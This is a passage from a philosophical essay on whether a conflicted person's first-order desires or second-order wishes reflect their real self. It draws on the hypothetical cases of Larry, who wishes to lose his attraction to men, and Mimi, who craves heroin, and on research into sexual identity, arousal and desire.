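The obvious check is therefore to offer Larry a second programme, at the same price, that promises to remove his disgust at sex with men and leave the attraction alone. If he signed up for both, he might be confused, desperate for any end to the conflict, or unable to say no easily. If he refused the second, an observer could be more confident that he wants what the first one promises. This inference also requires that he believe the first programme might work, since a man who paid only because his parents were watching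 could expect it to fail and still achieve his aim.

Even if Larry's payment is sincere, he may not object to the attraction itself. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a programme that reduced the v of visiting Ted to 0 would raise the value of having the choice to 4, and so would a reliable way of stopping Ted's invitations. If Larry only wants to keep away from Ted, he would pay the same for either, up to 3 units if he expects to give in and up to 2 if he expects to resist. If being free of the attraction is worth another 2 units to him, he would pay up to 5 for the programme if he expects to give in and up to 4 if he expects to resist, but no more than before to stop the invitations.

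This suggests a better test than the payment alone. Suppose Ted moves abroad and Larry is sure he will never meet another man who tempts him. If Larry cancels the programme, he was probably using it to control his conduct. If he keeps paying, he seems to want to lose the desire even though it can no longer affect his conduct. Larry will never be in this situation, so in practice an observer would have to ask him what he would do and trust his answer.

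None of this shows why he wants to lose the attraction. The 3 units by which he values staying at home over visiting Ted could come from a belief that the visit is wrong or from fear of what the neighbours would say, and the table would be the same either way. Moving him to a city where nobody knows him helps somewhat. If fear of exposure accounts for all 3 units, both options there have u = 4, and he would pay nothing to avoid the choice. If he acts from conviction, he would pay as much there as at home. His seven acceptances in the city don't show which motive he has, because a man of conviction with v = 5 would also have gone. It would be more informative to know whether he would still pay for the programme if he were moving to the city for good.

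People can also want fewer options when nothing tempts them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, consider a doctor who may add an experimental treatment to the standard ones. Adding it would raise her patients' expected benefit from 6 to 6.5, but whenever she didn't use it and it turned out to have been the best choice, someone could ask her why. If K is the intensity of this scrutiny, the menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K with the new treatment and 6 − 2K without it, so she prefers to leave it out if K is above one third. Similarly, even if Larry has no trouble refusing Ted's invitations, he might wish Ted would stop inviting him because he has to explain each refusal.

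Cheung and Wang point out that the scrutiny could come from someone else or from the doctor's own regret, and they use a single K for both. An observer who knew which menus she preferred and how she chose from them could work out how large K is, but not whose judgement she dreads. For Larry, changing the audience would help separate his neighbours' judgement from his own. It would not help if he is afraid of God, because God would also know about the evenings in the city.

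## Sexual desire in self-report, conduct and bodily response

Larry is invented, so we can't ask him whether he would keep paying for the programme if Ted moved abroad. We could ask a real man in his position, and could also ask whom he finds attractive, whom he sleeps with and what he calls himself. In a laboratory, we could measure how his body responds to films of men and of women. The results don't always agree, but a conflict between them doesn't necessarily mean that the man is lying, to others or to himself.

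### Attraction, behaviour and identity

Survey researchers distinguish attraction, behaviour and identity, all of which the word "gay" can describe. *Assessment of Heterosexual-Identified Men Who Have Sex With Men*, the protocol for an online study, defines attraction as a desire for sexual intimacy with a person or a group of people. Behaviour is what someone does sexually, alone or with others. Identity is the label someone uses, such as straight or gay, and the social group that goes with it. Larry is attracted to men, but he may never have had sex with one and may well call himself straight.

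*Discordance between sexual behavior and self-reported sexual identity* (Pathela, Hajat and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2003 survey by New York City's health department on how often men's sexual behaviour differs from their stated identity. The department dialled residential numbers at random and interviewed 4,193 men by telephone. The men gave their sexual identity in one part of the interview, and in another they said how many men, and then how many women, they had had sex with in the past year. According to a summary in American Family Physician (2006), 91.3 per cent called themselves straight and 3.7 per cent gay. Of those who called themselves straight, 9.4 per cent reported sex with at least one man and no women. Of all the men who reported sex with men, 72.8 per cent called themselves straight.

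These figures are probably much too high, for reasons given in a letter to the journal that the psychologist Throckmorton reproduces in *New York City study*. Interviewers asked about sex with men first and then read out a definition of sex that included vaginal sex. The straight-identified men who said yes were disproportionately married and foreign-born, and nearly all reported a single partner. Many may have misunderstood the question and counted their wives. When researchers repeated the survey two years later and asked about women first, far fewer men reported sex with men. Another article in the same issue of the journal put the share of straight-identified men who had had sex with a man in the past year at just over 1 per cent.

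A small rate of misunderstanding can distort the results this much because straight-identified men outnumbered gay-identified men by about 25 to 1. If 4 in 100 straight-identified men misunderstood the question, they would add about as many false reports as there were gay-identified men in the sample.

A later British survey, which used looser questions, also found a gap. According to *Sexual identity, attraction and behaviour in Britain*, 6.5 per cent of men aged 16 to 74 reported some attraction to men, and 62.4 per cent of these men identified as heterosexual. Among people who had ever had sex with someone of their own sex, 59.5 per cent of men and 65.3 per cent of women identified as heterosexual. But these questions count even very slight attraction, or a single encounter that a man of 70 had at 17. The survey is also some years old, and people may use the labels differently now.

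How much disagreement researchers find depends partly on how they define it. *A Comparative Analysis of Lifetime Medical Conditions and Infectious Diseases* uses an American survey in which women rated their attraction from 1 (only to the opposite sex) to 5 (only to the same sex). It counts a woman who calls herself heterosexual as discordant unless she chose 1. But a woman who chose 2 might reasonably think "heterosexual" describes her well enough.

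### Comparing reported and genital arousal

In laboratory studies of arousal, researchers usually show people sexual films and measure both their genital response and how aroused they say they feel. For men, a gauge records changes in the size of the penis. For women, researchers usually use a tampon-sized probe that records blood flow in the vaginal wall with reflected light. Participants rate their own arousal either with a lever during the film or on a scale afterwards.

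A meta-analysis published in 2010 combined 132 studies that compared reported and genital arousal, with 1,918 men and 2,505 women. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women, where 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring these correlations shows that each measure accounts for about 44 per cent of the variation in the other for men and 7 per cent for women.

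Most of these studies compared people with one another, to see whether those with the strongest bodily responses also reported the most arousal. To learn about Larry, it is more useful to know whether his reports rise and fall with his own bodily responses. Studies that compared each person's responses to several films found closer agreement, with average correlations of 0.91 for men and 0.43 for women. These studies included only 164 men and 133 women.

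Researchers disagree about why the figure is lower for women. Meston and Stanton (2018) discuss whether films made for men put women off, but the correlation was no higher with films designed for women. They also point out that men easily notice an erection, whereas women get less direct feedback. However, the meta-analysis also found that the correlation was no higher when researchers asked women about their genital sensations instead of their general arousal, which is hard to reconcile with the feedback explanation.

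The method of measurement accounts for some of the difference. Women may be unable to feel the changes in blood flow that the probe detects. In studies that measured the temperature of the external genitals instead, the correlation between temperature and women's reported arousal was 0.55, although only 97 women took part. The choice of films also affects the correlation. If every film arouses a woman about equally, the correlation can be low even if her reports are accurate, because neither measure varies much. In one experiment, the correlations were 0.48 for women and 0.53 for men when non-sexual films were included, but 0.29 and 0.60 with sexual films alone.

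Later work has found a smaller difference between women and men in how closely reported arousal matches genital arousal. *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men* reports correlations of 0.43 for women and 0.57 for men, using films that ranged from human couples to mating animals. Women also differ a great deal from one another. Suschinsky (2019) notes that studies have found positive, negative and no relationships between women's reported and genital arousal. In *Interoception and sexual response in women with low sexual desire*, the two measures were significantly related only among women who scored low on a scale of listening to the body, even though paying attention to the body might be expected to bring them closer together.

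### Why arousal is not the same as wanting

Arousal is a reaction to something a person sees, feels or imagines, while a desire is for something to be the case. Larry might be aroused by a film of two men without wanting to do what they are doing. He might also long for an evening with Ted on a day when nothing arouses him.

The clearest evidence that genital arousal can occur without desire is that some women have reported arousal, and even orgasm, during sexual assault. In laboratories, heterosexual women often respond physically to films of women while reporting little or no arousal. The sexologists Meredith Chivers and Ellen Laan have each suggested that women's genital response is an automatic reflex to sexual cues, and one conjecture is that it evolved because lubrication prevents injury. Whether or not that conjecture is right, a bodily response does not amount to consent or desire.

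People can also feel aroused without a matching bodily response, as some men with erectile difficulties do. In trials, sildenafil (Viagra) generally increased women's genital response without making them feel more aroused.

Genital arousal is still some evidence of attraction, especially in men. *Robust evidence for bisexual orientation among men* compares men's responses to films of women and of men with their positions on the Kinsey scale, which runs from 0 (exclusively heterosexual) to 6 (exclusively homosexual). The difference between a man's genital responses to the two kinds of film correlated with his Kinsey score at 0.84, and the correlation for the arousal he reported was 0.92.

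Larry's disgust would make his results harder to interpret. *Disgust versus Lust*, a study of women, suggests that the arousal women report may reflect conscious judgement and the cultural meaning of what they see, while genital arousal may come from faster, unconscious processing. If men are similar, Larry's upbringing could change what he says he feels more than it changes how his body reacts. That would explain a mismatch between the two, but being faster wouldn't make his bodily response a better guide to what he wants.

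### "Wanting" and "liking" in the brain

A person can also feel drawn to something without getting much pleasure from it. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge use "wanting", in quotation marks, for the motivational pull that the brain attaches to a reward or to reminders of it, and "liking" for the pleasure of getting the reward.

In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment that changed their minds. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains most involved in reward. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when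 the researchers put a sweet solution into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal.

After the researchers trained the rats to dislike the sweet taste, the rats gaped at it instead of licking, so the licking was not just a fixed reflex to sugar. Other experiments showed the reverse of the original effect. Extra dopamine activity made rats pursue food more, but they showed no more pleasure in eating it.

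An observer who judged only by what the rats pursued would have wrongly concluded that they no longer enjoyed sugar. On the most widely held theory, a desire is a tendency to act, so the rats enjoyed sugar without desiring it.

There is evidence that wanting and liking are separate in people too. People given drugs that suppress dopamine report wanting rewards less, but not liking them less. Some medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling or pursuit of sex. Mimi's craving for heroin could similarly grow while her enjoyment of it stayed the same.

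But "wanting" in this sense is narrower than ordinary wanting. As *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, it need not involve a conscious goal. Conversely, a man may want to go to the dentist without feeling any pull towards the chair. (Heathwood's two senses of "want" are a different distinction again, since both are kinds of desire and "liking" is a response to getting something.)

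The separation may also be unusual in everyday life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and that many of the exceptions involve addiction or artificial interference with dopamine. So the rats give us no reason to think that Larry is drawn to Ted but wouldn't enjoy his company. They also don't bear directly on his wish to lose the attraction, because a rat can "want" or "like" sugar without having any opinion about its own motives.

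### Concealment, ignorance and self-deception

Suppose a man regularly has sex with men but calls himself straight and tells a researcher he isn't attracted to men. Calling himself straight need not be a mistake. Throckmorton suspects that younger people use "gay" to mean attracted to the same sex, while older people may hear it as a statement of approval. A man who hears it as approval could admit to the attraction and still not call himself gay. But this doesn't explain why the man in the example denies the attraction.

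A man who doesn't report his attraction to men may know about it and choose not to say so. If so, his answer should depend on who is asking and what he risks by telling them. KFF Health News' *About 40% of MSM in New York City Do Not Disclose* describes a survey in which 39 per cent of the men who have sex with men had not told their doctors, although they did tell the researchers. *Non-disclosed men who have sex with men* reports on a city in China where researchers used the genetics of HIV to trace how it had spread among men who have sex with men. Some men in these networks had first told health workers that they were heterosexual and disclosed sex with men only later, during long-term care, though they presumably knew about it all along.

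Alternatively, he may sincerely not know. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They had no obvious reason to lie. A man who doesn't know should give the same answer in private as in public, and should accept a correction fairly readily when he sees the record. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for his denial if the attraction is weak, or if the evidence is a pattern in small choices, than if he has had sex with men for years.

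If the man is deceiving himself, he has good evidence of his attraction, but a motive keeps him from accepting what it shows. He would probably deny the attraction even in private, as an ignorant man would, but he would resist correction. He might blame each encounter on drunkenness or loneliness, yet readily conclude that another man with the same history was gay. He might also avoid situations that would test his belief, though this alone proves little, because a man hiding his attraction from others has reasons to avoid the same situations.

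None of these tests is decisive. A frightened man may not trust a promise of anonymity, so he may repeat a false denial even in private. An ignorant man may reject a correction because he distrusts the researcher.

The three explanations have different implications for second-order desires. A man who conceals his attraction may be happy with it and only want to keep his job. A man who doesn't know he is attracted to men can hardly be trying to lose that attraction. A man who deceives himself may deny the attraction because he wishes he didn't have it, or because he fears what it would mean for his marriage. Larry, as Alicorn describes him, notices his attraction and is repelled by it, so of the three explanations only concealment could apply to him.

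### From group averages to one man

A correlation of 0.84 is very high for psychology, but it leaves a good deal of room for error about one man. If the Kinsey scores in such a study had a standard deviation of 2 points, predictions from genital arousal would typically miss by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The study also included only men who responded strongly enough in the laboratory. A man as uneasy about the films as Larry might not have responded enough to be included, or might never have volunteered.

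A positive result is more likely to be wrong when a test looks for something rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 men who call themselves straight are mainly attracted to men. A test that classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly would pick out 45 of the 50, along with 95 of the other 950. Only 32 per cent of those 140 men would be mainly attracted to men, so telling a man with a positive result that he was secretly gay would be wrong about two times in three.

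The Kinsey scale is itself based on what men say about themselves. Researchers trust the genital measure largely because it agrees with honest answers, but that agreement can't show that the body is right and the man wrong when the two conflict. In Larry's case, they may not conflict. He already knows that he finds Ted attractive, and his body could respond in the same way if he were delighted by the attraction.

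## Which of two conflicting desires is the person's own

Suppose an observer knows that Larry is attracted to Ted, sincerely wishes he weren't, and would keep paying for the programme even if Ted moved abroad. Anyone who wants to help Larry still has to decide which of the two desires to act on. Philosophers often approach this by asking which desire is really his. Both are his in the sense that they occur in him and affect what he does, but there seems to be a stronger sense too. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, credits Frankfurt's 1971 article with renewing interest in when a mental state "belongs" to a person.

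According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), some philosophers expect the answer to explain what it is to be free, and others expect it to explain what it is to value something. An observer trying to work out Larry's values needs the second explanation.

### The argument for the second-order desire

The case for siding with Larry's wish has three premises:

1. A person can reject one of her own desires.
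2. If she rejects a desire, it is external to her. It may still move her, but only as an outside force would.
3. What remains when we leave out the external desires is what she values.

It would follow that Mimi values staying clean and that Larry values being free of his attraction.

The first premise is well supported. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan recalls repeatedly telling himself, his family and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, sincerely each time, and then using. Mimi similarly rejects her craving, and Larry rejects his attraction.

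The second premise is much more doubtful, because rejecting something doesn't usually make it foreign. A man who despises his own envy is still envious, and saying that the envy isn't his would be a poor excuse. Mimi's craving can at least feel like an outside force, since it hardly responds to anything else she thinks or wants. But Larry's attraction may be bound up with his affection for Ted and his hope of not being alone, and it is hard to see how disapproval could make all of that external. Knobe's reversed case also counts against the premise, because Sandra rejects her aversion to heroin, yet hardly anyone concludes that the aversion isn't hers. And if Larry hates the attraction when he is in church and hates his disgust when he is with Ted, the premise oddly implies that both are external and that he has no desire of his own on the subject.

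The third premise works fairly well for Mimi. Without the craving, she still wants her health, her friends and her work, and she probably values all three. But people also have habits and whims they have never thought about, and they don't necessarily value those just because they have never rejected them. Larry's remaining desires include the wish to be straight, which he has never rejected but may never have examined either.

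### Frankfurt on identification

Larry might also want to stop wanting to be straight, which would be a third-order desire. If a desire becomes his own only when a higher one supports it, the third-order desire needs the support of a fourth-order one, and so on without end. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters describes how Frankfurt kept adding to his theory to stop this regress, and doubts that Frankfurt succeeded.

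Frankfurt's first idea was that a person can identify with a desire, meaning that he sides with it so decisively that no question about it remains at any higher level. Frankfurt later compared this to checking a sum repeatedly, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. The person eventually stops because he has decided that he doesn't need another check, even if he isn't certain it would give the same result. Similarly, Larry might decide that he is against his attraction and stop asking whether he should be. According to the notes, identifying with a desire, like having a second-order volition, doesn't require approving of it.

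A decision can be hasty, however, and Frankfurt later put more weight on wholeheartedness, which means not being divided about what one wants. *Desires and Beliefs* gives the resulting condition that the person must be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no aversion to it at any higher level. This stops the regress because satisfaction is only the absence of an objection and needs no further support. If Larry wants to lose the attraction and has no aversion to that wish, the wish is his own. If he sometimes wants to be rid of the wish, he is divided, and Frankfurt's theory does not yet settle which desire is his own.

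But people can lack objections for poor reasons. A 19-year-old Larry who has never met a happy gay couple might be fully satisfied with his wish, and so might a man too tired or depressed to question anything. Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that Frankfurt's analysis fails because it depends on the attitudes people have towards their own desires. *Identification and Autonomy* argues that Frankfurt broadened the idea of identification so much that it no longer separates a person's own desires from alien ones.

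In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) emphasised reason and love, which he thought give people decisive motives and limit what they can do. This helps identify which desire is Mimi's own if she loves her children and only craves heroin, but it helps less with Larry, who may love his family and also come to love Ted.

### Watson on what a person judges to be good

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, made a simpler objection to the whole approach. Second-order volitions are just desires, so adding them to a conflict only gives the person more desires to choose between. Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins, and someone could be just as indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins. Watson thought that calling one of them a decisive commitment was arbitrary if it only meant that the person refuses to form desires of a higher order. If commitment is what matters,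 people could commit themselves directly to a course of action, without forming any desire about a desire.

Watson instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. He imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The mother wants to drown the child but sees no value in doing so, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

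This reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. People usually start by asking what is most worth doing, and rarely by asking which of their desires should move them. Mimi wants not to act on her craving because she judges that a life without heroin is better, and her second-order volition matters because of that judgement.

Under Watson's distinction, the answer depends on whether Larry's wish comes from habit or from his own judgement. Watson describes a woman whose upbringing has left her averse to all divorce, although she can see no reason to stay in her own marriage. She may feel guilty and even call divorce wicked, but the aversion comes only from habit, so it isn't one of her values. If Larry's wish is like that, it has no more authority than a craving. But if he calmly judges that sex between men is wrong, the wish expresses his values and Watson's account favours it, although most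 readers would side with the attraction.

Watson accepts that his distinction is hard to draw from behaviour. To value something is partly to want it, so an observer can't identify a person's values just by listing what she pursues. Her statements can mislead too, because a strong desire may temporarily change what she judges to be good. Mimi may say heroin is worth it when she craves it and deny this before and after. Watson suggests people regret such lapses of judgement in calmer moments. But when Larry is in the city with Ted, he might think there is nothing wrong with loving a man, and after church on Sunday he might think it wicked. If he is calm on both days and regrets each judgement on the other, his regret doesn't show which judgement reflects his values.

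### Lewis on wanting to want

The philosopher David Lewis thought that second-order desires could explain valuing after all. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) summarises his theory that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. That definition leaves open what kind of attitude valuing is, and Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it.

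His proposal explains how Mimi can desire heroin without valuing it, since she doesn't want to desire it. It also ties values to motivation and needs no special faculty for detecting what is good. Watson could still ask why this further desire should determine what she values.

A person can also want to have a desire without valuing its object. Frankfurt's physician wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't value taking it. We could exclude his case by counting only desires that people want to have for their own sake. But Odysseus would remain a counterexample if he wants to feel the Sirens' pull for its own sake, because he still sees no value in steering onto the rocks.

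Larry's wish to lose the attraction suggests that he doesn't value sex with Ted, but he could want to lose one desire without wanting to have another. To determine what he does value on this account, we would need to know whether he also wants to desire women, or celibacy, or nothing in particular.

Lewis distinguishes what someone values now from what is a value, and he thinks the latter depends on what we would value under ideal conditions. Someone could therefore accept that Larry's wish expresses what he values and still think Larry would value something else if he understood his situation better. The theory makes values depend on human psychology, and Lewis admits that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different.

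### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has learned that helping a slave escape is theft from the owner, and he feels morally bound to hand Jim over. When he meets men hunting for runaways, he can't do it. He lets them think that the man on his raft is his father and has smallpox, so they keep away. Huck is ashamed afterwards, but most readers admire him.

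Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call Huck's case inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, as Mimi does when she takes a dose. Huck also acts against his judgement, but he does the right thing. If a person's real self consisted of his considered judgements or his higher-order volitions, Huck's loyalty to Jim would be an alien impulse that happened to have a good result, and he would deserve no credit for it.

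Arpaly and Schroeder propose that praise and blame depend on the whole self. On their view, beliefs and desires are well integrated if they are deep and don't conflict with other deep parts of someone's personality. The better integrated the beliefs and desires behind an action are, the more of the person it expresses. Reason has no special position, so a desire can be well integrated without being endorsed, or superficial despite being endorsed. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of related views on which someone's motives can reveal more about what she truly cares about than her misguided judgements do.

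On this account, an observer should look at how a desire connects with the rest of a person's life. Larry's attraction may have lasted for years and shaped whom he notices, whom he misses and what he hopes for. That would make it deep, whatever he thinks of it. But his wish may also be deep, if it draws on his faith, his love for his parents and his idea of a decent life. Because the two desires conflict, each makes the other less integrated with the rest of his life. The account would favour the attraction if Larry were only repeating what his parents told him, and the wish if his whole life were religious.

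Mimi's craving is strong but not necessarily deep, and it clashes with most of what she cares about. Not every addict is like her. According to a comment on the University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy* page, the ethicists Julian Savulescu and Bennett Foddy claim that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire. If a woman's friends, routines and pleasures all centred on heroin, her craving would be well integrated, and her occasional wish to quit might be the superficial desire.

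Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support the lessons philosophers have taken from it, particularly because Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's needlessly elaborate plan to free Jim in the final part. This matters more to Twain's readers than to the argument, since we can imagine a boy who fits the philosophers' description. A bigger problem is that readers already know slavery is wrong, so we may be giving Huck credit only because his loyalty is good, rather than because it is deep. Also, even if someone deserves praise for acting on a desire, it doesn't follow that others should help satisfy it.

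### Desires with a suspicious history

Many people who distrust Larry's wish would point to where it came from. Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, tests this kind of reasoning with four characters:

- A psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him, so that he gets a strong urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees a necktie.
- Jill wants to bark at people in neckties because, in her culture, mourners wear ties and barking is the respectful way to greet them.
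- Hansel wants to want to work harder, so he conditions himself until he does.
- Another psychologist conditions Gretel to want to come back for more conditioning, and she then consents to it.

Jack's desire seems alien to him, while Jill's and Hansel's seem to be their own. Consent appears to explain the difference between Jack and Hansel, but Gretel consents too, and her consent is worth very little.

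Noggle's explanation is that conditioning can implant a quasi-belief, a state that produces desires as a belief does but doesn't respond to reasoning and can't be found by introspection. Someone who wants p and believes or quasi-believes that q promotes p will, other things being equal, come to want q. Noggle once cut himself while opening a box. The following week he drew his hand back from the knife, although he still believed the risk was small. Children learning baseball likewise flinch from the ball even when they are convinced that catching it is safer.

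A desire is alien, on his account, if it comes from a quasi-belief that contradicts something the person believes. Jack's conditioning might have given him the quasi-belief that barking at ties prevents pain, which he knows is false. Whether Hansel's desire to work is alien depends on how he acquired it. Suppose a colleague gives him a biscuit whenever he works hard. If he is starving, he may acquire the quasi-belief that work relieves hunger, and the desire will be alien once he believes that it doesn't. If he is well fed and the biscuit makes him proud, he may acquire the quasi-belief that work improves his self-esteem, which he also believes. An observer could in principle tell the two cases apart, because only the first Hansel should work harder when hungry.

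Larry's disgust might have a similar origin. Suppose childhood scoldings taught him to expect shame from any closeness with a man. As long as he believes such closeness is shameful, the quasi-belief agrees with his beliefs and the disgust is not alien. If he later changes his mind and still recoils, the disgust becomes alien, although its history is the same. Noggle's test therefore depends less on a desire's history than on whether it fits what the person believes now.

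Mimi's case is harder for the theory. She has learned from using heroin that a dose brings relief, and she knows that it does. Her craving would count as alien only if what she learned went beyond the truth, for example by making the relief seem much greater than she believes it to be. Noggle calls his theory partial, and it covers only desires that come from other desires. If Larry's attraction is basic, as hunger is, the theory doesn't apply to it.

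#### What is wrong with Larry's upbringing

People also learn at home to be honest and to dislike cruelty. *Unprincipled Virtue*, a Metapsychology review of a book by Arpaly, makes the related point that we can be responsible for beliefs we acquired in childhood without much reasoning or self-control, and that heredity and upbringing determine much of who anyone is. Larry didn't choose the causes of his attraction either, so an unchosen origin can't discredit the wish without also discrediting the attraction.

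His parents' methods might be the problem. If his parents frightened him or kept him from hearing other views, he had little chance to notice that they were wrong. But a teacher could frighten a child into learning that 7 × 8 is 56, and nobody would advise the child to give up the belief. Bad methods are a reason to check what someone has learned, though the check might show that it is true.

Another test is whether Larry would keep the wish after learning exactly how he acquired it. The wish would fail if it depended on his believing that he had worked it out for himself. The test is less useful if the wish came from a thorough upbringing, which might also have given him the standards he uses to judge it. He would then be in Gretel's position. A person who learned as a child to hate cruelty would pass the test for the same reason, and we wouldn't want to call that hatred alien.

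It seems to me more likely that most people who object to Larry's upbringing think it taught him something false.

### Whether Larry is mistaken about what is right

A commenter on Alicorn's essay proposed that Larry really wants to do the right thing and mistakenly believes that homosexuality is wrong, so he wishes to be straight. Mimi, on this account, wants to be healthy, have friends and do something with her life, and she correctly believes that heroin will prevent this. Larry's conflict would disappear if he lost his false belief, while learning more about heroin would only strengthen Mimi's wish to stop wanting it.

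This diagnosis explains why the two cases seem so different, and it doesn't favour either level of desire. The commenter went too far in saying that Larry probably has no second-order desire not to be gay, because a desire can depend on a belief and still be a desire.

#### Harmless heroin

The commenter tested the diagnosis with the harmless heroin described earlier. If she objects only to the harm heroin does her, she should stop minding the craving once the heroin is harmless.

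Accepting harmless heroin doesn't prove that Mimi never minded the craving itself. Suppose she values the pleasure of heroin at 4, the damage it does her at −10, and having the craving at −c, where c is zero or more. Ordinary heroin then has a total value of −6 − c, so she wants to be rid of it whatever c is. Harmless heroin has a total value of 4 − c. If c is 0, she has no complaint left. If c is 3, she will accept the new drug but would still prefer its pleasures without the craving. If c is 5, she will want to quit even though the drug does her no damage.

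The commenter suggested that if Mimi still objected, she might be mistaken, because her wish could be left over from the days of ordinary heroin. That is possible, but she might also dislike depending on a drug, or want her happiness to come from things she has done. An observer who dismisses these reasons is no longer reporting what she values.

This test has no exact equivalent for Larry. Moving to a tolerant town would remove the gossip and the danger, but according to the diagnosis, he objects because he thinks the relationship is wrong, so only changing his mind would remove the objection.

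#### The observer's own ethics

The commenter defended the diagnosis with a parable about aliens who care above all about sorting pebbles into prime-numbered heaps. One alien loves heaps of 11 but is ashamed of this because his parents taught him that 11 isn't prime. He is mistaken about arithmetic, but his desires don't conflict. Another reader replied that Larry's parents would tell the same story with 9 in place of 11, and their alien would be right to be ashamed because 9 isn't prime.

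Larry and his parents have no agreed way to check whether a relationship with Ted would be wrong, whereas anyone can check whether a number is prime. The commenter used "morality" to mean good things such as love, happiness and fairness, and concluded that the relationship would be right because it would increase them. Larry's parents would reject that definition.

Larry might hold mistaken factual beliefs that evidence could correct, such as that gay men are never happy or that his mother would never speak to him again. An observer can also say, without taking a moral position, that Larry would give up his wish if he stopped believing that homosexuality is wrong. But calling that belief mistaken is a moral claim, and although the observer may well be right, nothing in Larry's behaviour or psychology shows it.

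### A religious man who keeps the wish

The diagnosis is least convincing when the person has thought carefully and still disagrees with the observer. Suppose Martin is gay and has lived in a tolerant city for years, some of them happily with another man. He has read the arguments on both sides, and nobody is threatening him. He concludes that God asks him to be celibate, and he wishes he were no longer attracted to men.

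Watson contrasts two men who resemble Martin in different ways. One thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no value in acting on them. The other chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him, but admits that he is giving up something of value. Martin reasons like the second man but also wants the attraction gone, perhaps because it makes his vow harder to keep, or because he thinks a life without it would be closer to God.

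Most of the accounts above would count Martin's wish as his own. He has no aversion to it at any higher level, so he meets Frankfurt's condition. The wish expresses a calm judgement about how to live, as Watson requires, and it fits well with the rest of his religious life, which is what matters to Arpaly and Schroeder. It also agrees with his beliefs, so Noggle's test gives no reason to call it alien.

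An observer who claims that full reflection would have changed Martin's mind needs evidence beyond the conclusion he reached. Such evidence might be that Martin avoids certain arguments, or that his view changes whenever he is away from his congregation. Without it, the observer is using agreement as the measure of reflection. The observer disagrees with Martin about God or ethics, and it would be misleading to call that a discovery about what he really wants.

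Martin's wish is his own, but it may be impossible to fulfil, and fulfilling it might not be good for him. He remembers his years with his partner as happy, and if he feels that he has given up something of value, the attraction seems to be his own too.

### Whether either desire has to win

Perhaps neither desire is more Larry's own than the other. On all of the accounts so far, some feature, such as a higher level or greater depth, gives one desire a better claim, but both desires can have each of these features. On this view, an observer should report the conflict and stop trying to decide which desire is Larry's own.

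Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness makes Larry's division look like a failure on his part. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticises this ideal, which treats inner harmony as healthy and consistency as ethically best, and argues that it demands a substantial sacrifice. Larry could become undivided by giving up his faith or any hope of loving a man, and he might reasonably think that either was too much to lose for harmony. Watson also allows that a person's values may conflict in ways that nothing can resolve, though he suspects that someone who is divided severely enough has no standpoint at all.

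Describing both desires can also be more informative than deciding which one is the person's own. An observer might say that Larry is attracted to Ted, that he wishes he weren't, and that the wish depends on a moral belief but the attraction doesn't. Someone who knew only that "the real Larry is gay", or only that he wants to be straight, would not expect him both to pay for the programme and to accept Ted's invitations in the city.

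This approach is harder to accept for Watson's squash player, who would rightly protest if we told him that the urge to smash his opponent's face was as much his own as his wish to play fairly. But we can agree with him without supposing that in every conflict one desire is more the person's own than the other. If a desire can be more or less a person's own, his urge is only slightly his, because it lasts a few seconds and has little to do with the rest of his life. Larry's two desires may both be largely his own.

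Anyone helping Larry would still have to act, and could choose on other grounds, such as what he asks for, what he would lose with each option and whether he could change his mind later. He could spend an evening with Ted and still refuse the next invitation, but a programme that really removed the attraction might be impossible to reverse if he came to think that nothing had been wrong with the attraction.

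## How observers decide which desire is the real one

Anyone who tries to help Larry will probably have an opinion about which of his two desires is really his. Psychologists have found that such opinions depend a lot on what the observer thinks is morally right.

### Two stories about Mark

Mark Pierpont was a devotee of the "ex-gay" movement who disapproved of his own attraction to men. In 2011, Knobe described two views of who Pierpont really was. The first is that his urges reveal his real self even though he rejects them, and the second is that his real self lies in the values he stands by. According to Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, Knobe thinks the first view is more popular with the public, while most philosophers prefer something like the second. The commentator Noah Millman rejected both. In remarks quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), he bets that Pierpont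 would say the real him is the man in conflict, since the desires and the repression both come from him.

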